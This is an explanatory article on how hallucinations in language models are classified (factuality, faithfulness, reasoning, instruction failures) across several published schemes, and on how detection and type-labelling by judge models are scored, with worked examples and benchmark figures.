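# Types of hallucination in language models: how they are divided and how well each is recognised

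## What a hallucination is and how recognition is scored

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what should come next. A hallucination is a part of its output that reads plausibly but is false, lacks support in the evidence it should rest on, or does not fit the request or the rest of the output. According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), machine translation researchers first used the word for translations unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers then applied it to anything in a summary that the original document did not support, even if it was true. As models improved, people also began using it for plain factual mistakes. The older senses are still in use, so the word now covers several kinds of failure.

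Telling types of hallucination apart helps readers know how to check them. A reader can check a false date in an encyclopedia, an unsupported sentence against the source document, and a bad inference by rereading the argument. Many people now use one model to check another's output, and researchers call the checking model a judge. If the judge reports only that something is wrong, the reader still has to work out which type of error it is.

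### Factuality and faithfulness

Suppose a visitor to Paris gives a model this invented leaflet, which has a mistake in it:

> The Eiffel Tower opened in 1887. Staff close the top floor whenever the wind is strong. The top floor is shut this morning.

The visitor asks what to know about the tower before going. Here are three possible answers:

- The tower opened in 1887.
- Gustave Eiffel's company built the tower.
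- The top floor is shut this morning, so the wind must be strong.

The tower opened in 1889, although builders started work in 1887. A model that gives the leaflet's date copies its source exactly but tells the visitor something false. The answer about Gustave Eiffel's company is true but is not in the leaflet. The answer about the wind uses two accurate readings of the leaflet to draw a conclusion that does not follow, since a broken lift would also shut the top floor. The wind may well be strong this morning, but that would not make the inference valid.

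A factuality error is a claim that conflicts with world knowledge or cannot be found in it. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) divides these errors into contradictions of established knowledge and fabrications. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) makes the same division and counts claims that no available source could verify as fabrications. A faithfulness error is output that departs from the instruction, the supplied source or the earlier conversation, or contradicts itself, whether or not it is true of the world. For the leaflet, faithfulness is judged against the supplied source.

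A claim can therefore pass either test and fail the other, as Belikova and Rykov point out in *Mycelium* (2026), a study of how researchers build tests for hallucination detectors. The 1887 answer is faithful but false, and the Gustave Eiffel answer is true but unfaithful. Many errors fail both tests. In an example from *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), an article reports that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a summary claims that the regulator rejected it. The wind answer is harder to place because the survey on uncertainty quantification counts failures of logic as faithfulness errors, while other schemes give reasoning its own category.

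Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, wrote the two criteria as formulas. Let *R* be the reference text, and read *R* ⊨ *c* as "*R* gives sufficient evidence for claim *c*". A value of 1 means hallucination:

$$y_{\text{faith}} = 1 \iff \text{some claim } c \text{ in the answer has } R \not\models c$$

$$y_{\text{fact}} = 1 \iff \text{some claim } c \text{ has } R \models \neg c, \text{ or is specific, checkable and untrue}$$

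If the leaflet is *R*, the 1887 answer scores 0 for faithfulness and 1 for factual correctness, and the Gustave Eiffel answer scores the reverse. The wind answer scores 1 for faithfulness, but its score for factual correctness depends on the actual weather, so neither formula seems to capture what is wrong with it.

A model that ignored the leaflet and answered "1889" would score 1 on both formulas, because the factual criterion also counts any contradiction of the reference. This makes sense when *R* is a list of correct answers to quiz-style questions, the setting Valjakka and colleagues had in mind, but it gives the wrong result when the reference contains a mistake.

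The choice of criterion changes the results. Valjakka and colleagues had people label 900 question-and-answer pairs for factual correctness, then had judges label the same pairs. For most pairings of judge and answering model, the judge agreed more with the human labels when the prompt described factual correctness instead of faithfulness. Under the faithfulness wording, judges are liable to mark down answers for adding true details that the short reference lacks.

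In an example from Liu and colleagues, a passage puts Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and a model, asked where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call that a hallucination, but a researcher who studies general question answering might not. Liu and colleagues propose that whoever builds a test should state what counts as the truth and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. An output then contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false by that standard. A claim of unknown status does not count as false. With the leaflet as the sole authority, the Gustave Eiffel answer would most naturally be classed as "unknown", and so not as a hallucination, although it is one under the faithfulness formula above.

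Another approach is to label each answer separately for factuality and for faithfulness, as annotators did for *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark (a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule). The prompts contained a role and a question but no document, so an unfaithful answer was one that misread the question. Two studies that both report "faithfulness" can therefore have measured different things.

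### What a single rate leaves out

Headlines about hallucination usually give one number. In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), reported a hallucination rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting. This means that on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall, the model guessed wrongly on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly, not that 59% of what it writes is made up.

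Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, described how the test works. The model receives a hard factual question with no source text and no tools. The instructions ask for the bare answer, and add that admitting ignorance is better than getting it wrong. A second model then grades the reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, keeps the original formula:

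$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partially correct} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The hallucination rate excludes correct answers. A model that answered 700 of 1,000 questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 177 of the other 300 would have a hallucination rate of 59%, although it answered only 17.7% of all the questions wrongly. How much a model knows is separate from how readily it declines to guess. In the published results, GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest share of correct answers, after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, but its hallucination rate was 59%, compared with the 4% that Artificial Analysis lists for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort.

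The figure measures only factual guessing. The prompt contains no source, so a model cannot add true details that the source lacks, and the bare answer contains no written inference that could be wrong. Of the three kinds of failure in the leaflet example, the test can therefore detect only false claims about the world. A model could handle the other two very badly without affecting its score.

Tests that do include several kinds of failure can lose the same information if their labels are only "hallucinated" and "not hallucinated". Belikova and Rykov point out that such labels don't distinguish between a contradiction, an unsupported addition, a swapped name and an invalid inference. Two models that each hallucinate in 10% of their answers would get the same score, even if one adds true background to summaries and the other invents drug doses.

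### Detection, type recognition and marking the span

Recognising a hallucination can mean three tasks. Detection is deciding whether a text contains any hallucination. Type recognition is deciding which label the hallucination carries, a label being the name of a category in a given scheme. Span marking is picking out the stretch of text that is wrong. For the answer about the wind, a judge doing all three would have to report that there is an error, that it is an error of reasoning, and that it is in the words "so the wind must be strong".

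A judge can succeed at one task and fail at another. It might flag the wind answer because the leaflet never mentions today's weather, and label it an unsupported addition. The detection would be correct, but the type would be wrong in a scheme that has a reasoning category. Marked spans can be converted into a verdict on the whole answer, since any marked span means "yes", but a "yes" doesn't show which span to mark.

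Even detection needs a rule for answers that are mostly right. The factual criterion of Valjakka and colleagues counts a whole answer as a hallucination if one detail is false. In *HalluScore*, annotators labelled an otherwise sound answer with a partial inaccuracy "no hallucination" and recorded the faulty span separately. Flagging the same answer can therefore count as a hit in one dataset and a false alarm in the other.

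Researchers usually give these tasks to a judge in a written prompt. In zero-shot prompting, the prompt describes the task without a worked example. One-shot prompting adds one example, such as the wind answer with its label and span filled in.

### Precision, recall, F1 and balanced accuracy

Most scores for detection and type recognition come from four counts. For a given label, true positives (TP) are items that carry the label and that the judge gave it. False positives (FP) are items the judge gave it wrongly, false negatives (FN) are items the judge missed, and true negatives (TN) are items the judge rightly left alone. Then:

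$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

$$F1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} \qquad \text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN} + \frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right)$$

Precision is the share of items flagged by the judge that were actually hallucinated, and recall is the share of hallucinated items that the judge flagged. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low. Balanced accuracy is the average of the recall on hallucinated items and the recall on clean ones.

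Accuracy alone is not enough to show how well a judge recognises hallucinations. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 answers, 100 contain a hallucination. A judge that never flags anything is right about the other 900, so its accuracy is 90%. A second judge flags 120 answers, 60 of them correctly. It raises 60 false alarms and misses 40 hallucinations, so its accuracy is also 90%. Balanced accuracy, however, is 0.50 for the first judge and 0.77 for the second. The second judge has a precision of 0.50, a recall of 0.60 and an F1 of 0.55.

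F1 has its own weakness because it depends on how common hallucinations are in the test set. Suppose the working judge scores 1,000 answers, half of them hallucinated, with the same catch and false-alarm rates as before. Its precision rises to 0.90 and its F1 to 0.72, although the judge is no better. Its balanced accuracy stays at 0.77. Real datasets differ by at least this much. In the sample of Valjakka and colleagues, human annotators found hallucinations in 72.3% of answers to one question set and 30.3% of answers to another. F1 scores from two such sets are not comparable without an adjustment.

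Scoring spans also requires deciding how closely the judge's marks must match the reference. Belikova and Rykov took 154 English examples that several people had marked, and scored each person's marks against the majority of the others. F1 was 0.288 when a span counted only if its boundaries matched exactly, and 0.653 when they counted overlapping characters. They also proposed a more lenient score that accepts any mark inside a reference span, but showed that marking a single character in each span gets a perfect 1.000 while covering only 3.1% of the wrong text.

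### Averaging over labels

Type recognition produces one F1 score per label, and most papers combine these into a single average. The three common ways of averaging can give very different results when one label is rare. The table below uses invented data for 200 hallucinated answers, of which only 20 contain a reasoning error. Rows give the correct label and columns give the judge's choice.

| Correct label | Judge: factuality | Judge: faithfulness | Judge: reasoning | Total | F1 |
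|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 90 | 8 | 2 | 100 | 0.86 |
| Faithfulness | 10 | 68 | 2 | 80 | 0.84 |
| Reasoning | 10 | 6 | 4 | 20 | 0.29 |

The judge used the reasoning label eight times and was right four times, so precision is 0.50. It caught 4 of the 20 reasoning cases, so recall is 0.20 and F1 is 0.29.

The macro average is the mean of the three F1 scores, (0.86 + 0.84 + 0.29) / 3 = 0.66. The weighted average multiplies each F1 by that label's share of the items and adds the results, 0.5 × 0.86 + 0.4 × 0.84 + 0.1 × 0.29 = 0.79. The micro average computes F1 from the counts pooled across all labels. When every item has exactly one correct label and is given exactly one label, each mistake is a false positive for one label and a false negative for another, so micro F1 equals accuracy, which here is 162 correct out of 200, or 0.81.

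So one table yields 0.66, 0.79 or 0.81, and a reader who saw only the micro score would not know that the judge misses four in five reasoning errors. If the judge never used the reasoning label and wrongly spread those eight answers over the other two labels, micro F1 would fall only from 0.81 to 0.79, while macro F1 would fall to 0.55.

Macro averaging makes the score noisier. If the judge had correctly labelled one of the ten reasoning errors it mistook for factuality errors, macro F1 would have risen from 0.66 to 0.68, but micro F1 would have risen by only 0.005. With 20 examples of a label, a gap of a few hundredths between two judges may be due to chance.

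Counting "no hallucination" as a label can also raise the score. If the same 200 answers are mixed with 800 clean ones, and the judge labels every clean answer correctly and mistakes none of the 200 for clean, micro F1 over the four labels rises to 0.96. The judge still catches only 4 of the 20 reasoning errors.

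## How the categories are drawn

Researchers classify hallucinations by comparing the model's output with the source document, the request, its earlier output or the facts. They disagree about which comparison matters most and which failures count as hallucinations, so the same faulty sentence can have different labels in two datasets.

### Three broad divisions

The oldest division still in common use compares the output only with its source. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines hallucination as output that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content" and divides it into intrinsic hallucination, which contradicts the source, and extrinsic hallucination, which the source neither supports nor contradicts. In one of the survey's examples, the source is a Chinese sentence meaning that Michael went to the bookstore on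 Thursday. The translation "Jerry didn't go to the bookstore" is an intrinsic hallucination, while "Michael happily went to the bookstore with his friend" is extrinsic because the source mentions neither his mood nor a friend.

Extrinsic hallucinations can be true, and Ji and colleagues point out that they can help by adding background. Most researchers treat them with caution because they can't check them against the source. The source varies by task. In summarisation it is the document, and in dialogue it is the earlier conversation, sometimes with extra knowledge supplied. For questions that came without a document, researchers mostly treated world knowledge as the source, so a factual mistake counted as an intrinsic hallucination.

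Questions without a document became the normal case once people started using chatbots. In a survey first circulated in 2023, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, replaced the two categories with three, one for each thing that the output can conflict with:

- Input-conflicting output deviates from what the user supplied, whether an instruction or a text. In their example, a summary changes a friend's name from Hill to Lucas.
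- Context-conflicting output contradicts something the model wrote earlier. A reply about the commissioner of the NBA, the American basketball league, starts with Adam Silver and ends with his predecessor, Stern.
- Fact-conflicting output contradicts world knowledge, or world knowledge cannot confirm it. A reply names the wrong mother for King Afonso II of Portugal.

Zhang and colleagues use "conflict" to cover more than contradiction. When they gave Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, some paragraphs about Steve Jobs and asked about his mentor, it named a Japanese temple that was not in the paragraphs. They called this input-conflicting, although it would be extrinsic under the older division. To keep the standard clear, they also classed all unverifiable content as fact-conflicting, but conceded that many people would not call an untested research idea a hallucination.

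Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, divided hallucinations into errors of factuality and errors of faithfulness. They argued that the older categories suited models built for one task, whereas newer assistants mostly make factual mistakes, and their users expect them to follow instructions.

They divide factuality hallucinations into contradictions and fabrications. A contradiction may get an entity wrong, as when a model credits Thomas Edison with the telephone, or a relation, as when it says he invented the light bulb, which he only improved. A fabrication may be unverifiable, like the claim that building the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger", an animal that never existed. It may also be an overclaim, like the claim that the tower is widely credited with starting the green architecture movement.

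Faithfulness hallucinations have three subtypes. In an instruction inconsistency, the model does something other than what the user asked. For example, when told to translate "What is the capital of France?" into Spanish, it answers the question instead. In a context inconsistency, the output contradicts the supplied text, as when the text places the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region and the summary places it in a mountain range. In a logical inconsistency, the output contradicts itself. For example, a model solving 2*x* + 3 = 11 correctly reaches 2*x* = 8 and then concludes that *x* = 3.

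### What belongs under the word

In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) argue that Huang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both confuse hallucination with lack of factuality. They propose comparing a model's output only with its training data and its input. If a model's training data ends in September 2023 and a user asks it in late 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics were held, the answer "Tokyo" is wrong, because Paris has held the Games since. Bang and colleagues do not count this answer as a hallucination, because it agrees with the training data. They do count a true answer that ignores the input. If a document says the 2024 Games took place on Mars and the user asks where they took place according to the document, "Paris" is an intrinsic hallucination.

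Bang and colleagues redefine "extrinsic" hallucination as content that is inconsistent with the training data and that the input neither supports nor refutes. In their example, a model describes the novels on sale at Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist.

Their main reason is that separate measures would show which problem a developer has fixed. Declining to answer when unsure makes a model hallucinate less but does not add to its knowledge, while access to current documents can help it give more correct answers. They add that people can dispute what is true, whereas the training data is a definite body of text.

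Under Bang and colleagues' proposal, a model that repeats a common falsehood from the web does not hallucinate, because any support in the training data counts. Huang and colleagues, however, use such a case, Edison and the light bulb, as an example of hallucination. The proposal is also hard to apply because outsiders can rarely search a model's training data. Bang and colleagues work around this by assuming that the data includes Wikipedia, and by asking about invented things to test what it lacks. That works for a test they design themselves, but it does not help a judge that has to label an answer from an unknown model.

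*The Map of Misbelief* (2025) also ties "extrinsic" to the training data, but uses the term for failures to recall facts that the data almost certainly contained. Huang and colleagues, summarising the older division, describe extrinsic output as output that neither the source nor outside knowledge can verify. A true detail that a model adds to a summary is therefore extrinsic by the original definition, but normally not by the three later ones.

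Researchers have both narrowed and widened the meaning of "hallucination". According to *A New Benchmark and Reverse Validation Method for Passage-level Hallucination Detection* (2023), researchers working on language models at the time used the word only for false or unverifiable statements, which excluded true additions. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* also includes ethical violations and confusion about time. Zhang and colleagues distinguish hallucination from ambiguity, bias, incompleteness and unhelpful refusals to answer. If a model gives two of the four steps for changing a tyre, they call the answer incomplete, not hallucinated. Other researchers count omissions as hallucinations in their finer schemes.

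### Finer labels: DiaHalu, FAVA and HAD

Annotators need labels they can apply to a particular sentence or reply. *DiaHalu* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines five labels for a collection of conversations between two models.

A *non-factual* reply conflicts with the facts or introduces something that does not exist. *Incoherence* covers replies that contradict the input, the earlier conversation or the speaker's own words. After discussing difficult cases, the annotators also used it for contextually inappropriate replies and for nonsense that is factual and on topic. *Irrelevance* means that a reply leaves the topic, or misses the question because the model misread its grammar. *Overreliance* means that the model relies too heavily on the context and responds seriously to a false or unanswerable statement. *Reasoning error* covers every error in the conversations where the models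 discuss mathematical problems, which are one of the four kinds of conversation.

Overreliance has no close counterpart in the three surveys. If a user asks which bus goes to the Eiffel Tower now that it has moved to Lyon, and the model suggests the number 12, the reply is on topic and consistent with the conversation, but it wrongly accepts the premise that the tower has moved.

Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, deal only with factual claims. They created their six labels for FAVA, a model that marks and corrects errors in answers to requests for information. They judge each claim against the web pages that a search for it returns. The examples below are theirs and concern the footballer Lionel Messi.

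| FAVA label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | One name, date or similar item is wrong, and replacing it makes the sentence true | Messi was born on 12 June 1987 (it was the 24th) |
| Relation | A verb, preposition or adjective misstates how things are connected | Messi acquired the club PSG (the club acquired him) |
| Sentence | The whole statement contradicts the evidence, and changing a phrase will not repair it | Messi was never captain of Argentina |
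| Invented | The statement depends on something that does not exist | Messi is known for his "airplane kick" |
| Subjective | The statement is an opinion without universal validity | Messi is the best player in the world |
| Unverifiable | The statement is factual, but no page found supports or contradicts it | Messi likes singing to his family |

The longest of the three lists comes from *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a family of models that detect, label and correct hallucinations. *HAD* extends the division into factuality and faithfulness to eleven labels, so that it could cover tasks as different as summarising, storytelling and arithmetic. The examples come from the 2025 preprint.

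| HAD label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task type inconsistency | The model does a different kind of task | Asked to add up a list, it removes the duplicates |
| Task requirement inconsistency | The task is right, but the format, length, subject or tone is wrong | Asked for a broad category, it gives a narrow one |
| Contradiction with input content | The output contradicts the supplied content | "Imposter Syndrome" becomes "Imposters Syndrome" |
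| Baseless information | The output adds unsupported details in a task that forbids them | Correcting the grammar of a sentence about a dog barking at its foe, the model adds a squirrel |
| Information omission | The output drops details that the task requires | The corrected sentence no longer mentions the foe |
| Contradiction within output content | The output contradicts itself or reasons badly | A recipe for a White Grapefruit Mule ends with a Red Grapefruit Mule |
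| Structural incoherence | The output is repetitive, disjointed or unfinished | A recipe lists the same quantity of milk twice |
| Factual recall error | One single fact is wrong | Messi now plays for Barcelona |
| Factual inference error | The output confuses several facts, leaves out key details or reverses cause and effect | Animators coloured older cartoons by computer |
| Fabricated entity | The output introduces something that does not exist | An underwater "Sapphire Lattice" makes tropical seas turquoise |
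| Fictional attribution | The output makes up a claim about something real | Tsar Nicholas II negotiated secretly with Britain over a new monarchy |

The first seven are faithfulness errors and the last four are factuality errors. Xu and colleagues also wrote criteria for separating labels that people might confuse. For example, a factual recall error must be consistent with the input, so a claim that contradicts both the supplied text and the facts counts as a contradiction with the input. The criteria allow only one marked error in each text, although Xu and colleagues acknowledge that real answers often contain several, which sometimes overlap.

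Cherif (2026) returned to broad categories, using three in *HalluScan*, a comparison of detection methods. Factual hallucinations contradict established knowledge. Faithfulness hallucinations contradict the supplied context or go beyond it. Instruction hallucinations break an explicit requirement in the prompt, such as one about format or length.

### The same errors under each scheme

The visitor's leaflet, with its wrong opening date and its notice that the top floor is shut, gives a way to compare the seven schemes. Here are five faulty replies, two of them familiar:

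- Copied date: "The tower opened in 1887."
- Open floor: "The top floor is open this morning."
- Pigeons: "The guards feed the pigeons before opening time." No source confirms or denies this.
- Wind: "The top floor is shut this morning, so the wind must be strong."
- Length: three accurate paragraphs, although the visitor asked for one sentence.

The entries below apply the published definitions to these invented replies, and another reader might settle some of them differently.

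| Scheme | Copied date | Open floor | Pigeons | Wind | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | no label | intrinsic | extrinsic | extrinsic | no label |
| Zhang and colleagues | fact-conflicting | input-conflicting | input- or fact-conflicting | input-conflicting | input-conflicting |
| Huang and colleagues | factual contradiction | context inconsistency | factual fabrication | logical inconsistency | instruction inconsistency |
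| Chen and colleagues, DiaHalu | overreliance or non-factual | incoherence | non-factual, if anything | incoherence, if anything | no label |
| Mishra and colleagues, FAVA | entity | unverifiable | unverifiable | excluded | no label |
| Xu and colleagues, HAD | factual recall error | contradiction with input | baseless information or fictional attribution | contradiction within output | task requirement inconsistency |
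| Cherif, HalluScan | factual | faithfulness | faithfulness | faithfulness | instruction |

Only the schemes of Huang and colleagues and of Xu and colleagues give each of the five replies a different label. Cherif puts three of them under faithfulness, so a judge could score well on that category without telling a contradiction from a bad inference. In FAVA, the reply about the open floor counts as unverifiable because replies are checked against the web, and few web pages would record whether the floor is open on a particular morning. The reply also contradicts the leaflet, which the visitor could spot immediately, but this doesn't affect the label.

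A label can depend on the task as well as the sentence. In HAD, the claim about the pigeons is baseless information if the visitor asked for a summary of the leaflet, and fictional attribution if the question was open, so a judge given only the answer cannot tell which label applies.

Ji and colleagues would not count the copied date as a hallucination, because it is faithful to the leaflet. Under DiaHalu it could be overreliance, which describes how the mistake arose, or non-factual, which describes the result. HAD's definition of "factual recall error" covers it, but the name is misleading because the model read the date in the leaflet and did not have to recall it.

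### Reasoning errors

Chen and colleagues gave reasoning errors their own label mainly because earlier researchers, whom they cite, had treated them as hallucinations. Their rule is easy to apply, because any error in a conversation about a mathematical problem counts as a reasoning error. But the label therefore shows where an error happened rather than what kind of error it is. If a model forgets how many days there are in a week during such a conversation, annotators label the mistake a reasoning error, although it is a factual one. The answer about the wind does not get this label, because the visitor's conversation is not about mathematics.

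Xu and colleagues class flawed reasoning as contradiction within the output. This follows from their definition of faithfulness errors as problems a reader can find without outside facts. For example, a reader can see that 2*x* = 8 does not give *x* = 3. Their scheme builds on that of Huang and colleagues, who had already classed such errors as logical inconsistencies.

This works well when a bad reasoning step produces two contradictory statements, but less well when an inference is invalid without being contradictory. Both halves of the wind answer could be true, so it contains no contradiction. HAD's definition of the label covers the answer because it mentions flawed reasoning, but HAD's criteria for checking examples require two parts of the output to contradict each other. An annotator who followed those criteria strictly would have to reject the wind answer, and no other label fits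 it better.

Mishra and colleagues exclude errors of logic, arithmetic and common sense in a footnote, without a separate argument. The exclusion fits their method, because a web search can show that a birth date is wrong but usually can't show that a conclusion doesn't follow. They also complain that several surveys, including those of Huang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues, stretch the word "hallucination" to cover errors that nobody can trace to particular words. That is a weak reason to exclude reasoning errors, since an error such as "*x* = 3" is easy to mark.

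Zhang and colleagues also have no reasoning category, so users of their scheme must decide where to put reasoning errors. *Hallucination-aware Optimization for Large Language Model-empowered Communications* (2024) uses the scheme for a model that counts the letter "t" in "Artificial Intelligence". It classifies a wrong count as fact-conflicting, because the correct number is a checkable fact. But counting is a small calculation, and Huang and colleagues classify the error in their equation under faithfulness. A judge that is bad at arithmetic would therefore look weak on factuality in one study and on faithfulness in another.

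On balance, a separate label for bad inferences seems better, provided it depends on the faulty step and not on the kind of conversation. A bad inference has to be corrected by redoing the step, and neither a better source nor a more careful reading of the leaflet would help. Datasets that label single steps of a solution come closer to classifying errors this way.

### Failure to follow instructions

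Cherif made instruction failures a main category because people increasingly use language models inside structured applications, where exact compliance is critical. If another program needs a list of dates and receives a paragraph, it may stop working even if the paragraph is accurate. The category includes wrong formats, wrong lengths, prohibited content and half-answered questions. Huang and colleagues treat the same kind of failure as a subtype of faithfulness hallucination, but exclude deliberate departures for safety, such as refusing a harmful request.

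Xu and colleagues use one label for a model that does the wrong task, such as removing duplicates from a list it should add up, and another for a model that does the right task but misses a requirement. Under their criteria, an output gets the second label only if it is otherwise consistent with the input and with world knowledge, so it need not contain a false statement.

The remaining schemes have little or no room for such failures. Zhang and colleagues put them in the input-conflicting category, along with misreadings of a supplied text, because they think such failures usually reflect a misunderstanding of what the user wants. DiaHalu labels a reply irrelevant if it misses the point of a question, but has no label for a relevant reply of the wrong length. Ji and colleagues compare the output with the source content, and Mishra and colleagues compare it with the web, so neither would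 detect that an answer is too long.

Mishra and colleagues' objection to marking particular words is much stronger here. If a model writes three accurate paragraphs where it should have written one sentence, no single phrase is wrong. Xu and colleagues therefore let the marked span cover the whole output, but this does not help a reader find the fault.

Cherif's reason shows that instruction failures matter, but not that they resemble the other hallucinations, which mislead people because they look right. A visitor who wanted one sentence can see at once that the reply is too long. Cherif's composite score combines factual accuracy, semantic coherence and the rate of fabrication, so it has no direct measure of instruction failures, even though the definitions make them a main category.

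### Testing the labels against four rules

A scheme is easier to use if its labels do not overlap, cover every case, depend on evidence the annotator has, and lead to different remedies. For each criterion, at least one pair of the labels above falls short.

*Incoherence* and *irrelevance* overlap in DiaHalu. If the visitor asks when the tower closes and the model recommends a restaurant, the reply is irrelevant because it is off topic. It is also contextually inappropriate, which is one of the annotators' grounds for incoherence. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some of their types are hard to tell apart in borderline cases, which their annotators settled by discussion and voting. A judge given only the short definitions cannot know what they decided. A rule of precedence would help, like the one in HAD that labels a claim "contradiction with input" whenever the input alone can refute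 it.

*Intrinsic* and *extrinsic* do not cover every case. The definition that Ji and colleagues use includes nonsensical output, but both of their categories concern the relation between a statement and the source. A model that repeats one accurate sentence from the leaflet ten times has written nonsense, yet it has neither contradicted the leaflet nor added to it. A summary that leaves out the closure of the top floor also fits neither category, because the leaflet supports every statement in the summary. Xu and colleagues added structural incoherence and information omission to cover these cases, which makes the list of categories to choose from longer.

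Annotators using FAVA may not be able to get the evidence they need to tell *invented* from *unverifiable*. Mishra and colleagues describe the two as closely related and apply "invented" when someone can verify that a central thing in the sentence does not exist. But a search can find nothing whether a football kick is imaginary or just obscure. To choose "invented", the annotator has to assume that the kick would appear somewhere on the web if it were real. That assumption is reasonable for a famous player's signature move, but much less so for a move used by a village team.

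*Sentence* and *unverifiable* can be hard to tell apart in the same way. In the worked example that Mishra and colleagues gave to the models they tested, one sentence says that a novel for younger children found its readers among older boys. They mark this sentence as contradicted by the evidence, but the accompanying reference text describes the book only as a juvenile novel, which does not rule out older boys.

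HAD has a related difficulty with *factual recall error* and *factual inference error*. The names refer to causes inside the model, which annotators cannot observe. The criteria instead use the number of facts involved. One wrong fact is a recall error, and a mistake involving several facts is an inference error. This rule is easier to apply, but it does not show whether the model failed to recall a fact or combined facts incorrectly.

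*Entity* and *relation* in FAVA break the last rule, because an editor fixes both by replacing a few words. For the other four labels, the editor removes the faulty statement. Mishra and colleagues also wanted the categories to show how much checking an error needs. One reference is often enough to correct a wrong name, whereas an invented book or event may require searching several sources.

Whether two types of hallucination need different remedies also depends on who handles them. An editor who finds a description of the imaginary shop Storyhouse and an outdated answer about the Olympics would delete the first and correct the second. A developer would train the model to respond that it has no information about the shop, and would give it access to recent news for questions about the Olympics.

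## Dialogues annotated by hand: which labels models recognise

Two datasets show how well models can assign such labels to conversations. In DiaHalu, Chen and colleagues applied their five labels to dialogues between two models. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025) introduced AuthenHallu, which applies the three labels of Zhang and colleagues to real conversations between people and chatbots. In both cases, people chose the correct labels and the models tested assigned theirs zero-shot. Those models date from 2023 to 2025 and have since been replaced, so their scores don't show what AI can do now, but they still help explain why models recognise some labels better than others.

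### How DiaHalu was built

Chen and colleagues wanted natural errors because many earlier datasets contained errors that researchers had told a model to write. They had two copies of the same OpenAI model, either ChatGPT-3.5 or GPT-4, talk to each other. Each copy received a topic and instructions, such as to keep every reply within three sentences. They removed badly formatted dialogues and near-duplicates from about 4,000 dialogues and kept 1,103, of which ChatGPT-3.5 wrote 748 and GPT-4 wrote 355.

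| Domain | Main topics | Dialogues | With a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge-grounded | General knowledge and common sense | 371 | 172 |
| Task-oriented | Everyday services and bus routes | 210 | 75 |
| Chit-chat | Open conversation between two invented personas | 263 | 99 |
| Reasoning | School mathematics problems | 259 | 130 |
| All | | 1,103 | 476 |

In the knowledge-grounded and task-oriented dialogues, one copy played a user and the other an assistant. Chen and colleagues read the user's turns, rewrote any that did not sound human, and had the models continue from there. The annotators labelled only the assistant's turns. In the other two domains, the researchers did not rewrite turns, and a hallucination could come from either speaker.

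The models were not asked to make errors, but their instructions encouraged some. In chit-chat, both speakers were told to use their imagination and allowed to switch topics quickly, so an abrupt change of subject may be the result of following instructions. Chen and colleagues also removed dialogues, partly to balance the hallucinated and clean ones, so the overall rate of 43% is not an estimate of how often these models hallucinate.

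For each hallucination, the annotators recorded the turn, the label and an explanation. In the sample that Chen and colleagues print, the assistant describes Pluto as a dwarf planet in the Kuiper Belt that used to count as the ninth planet. When the user later asks whether Pluto is in the solar system, the assistant says yes. The annotators labelled this second reply incoherence because, they said, it contradicts the first. But the Kuiper Belt is part of the solar system, so the two replies agree, and a judge that correctly found nothing wrong with them would have been marked wrong.

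### What the type scores count

Chen and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the model recognised that a dialogue contained a hallucination and chose the right label. In one prompt, they asked whether the dialogue contained any error. In the other, they told the model that the dialogue "inevitably contains hallucination errors" and asked for the type of the first one. The model had to reply with the number of one of the five labels, and there was no number for a clean dialogue.

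Writing F1 in terms of counts makes it easier to see how the two prompts fit together:

$$F1 = \frac{2 \times \text{correct labels}}{\text{labels the judge gave} + \text{labels the annotators gave}}$$

GPT-4's precision and recall in detection imply that it flagged 238 dialogues, of which 179 contained a hallucination. If it labelled only those 238 and got 115 right, its micro F1 would be 2 × 115 / (238 + 476), or 32.2 on a scale of 0 to 100. Chen and colleagues report 32.30. The same calculation exactly reproduces their figures for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, with 95 correct labels, and for ChatGPT-3.5, with 10. So each judge very probably labelled types only in the dialogues it had already flagged, and every hallucination it missed lowers its type score.

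| Judge | Non-factual | Incoherence | Irrelevance | Overreliance | Reasoning error | All (micro F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 29.38 | 25.00 | 5.71 | 4.65 | 55.66 | 32.30 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 18.97 | 30.49 | 11.36 | 4.76 | 45.41 | 26.72 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 1.16 | 4.26 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 9.66 | 3.93 |

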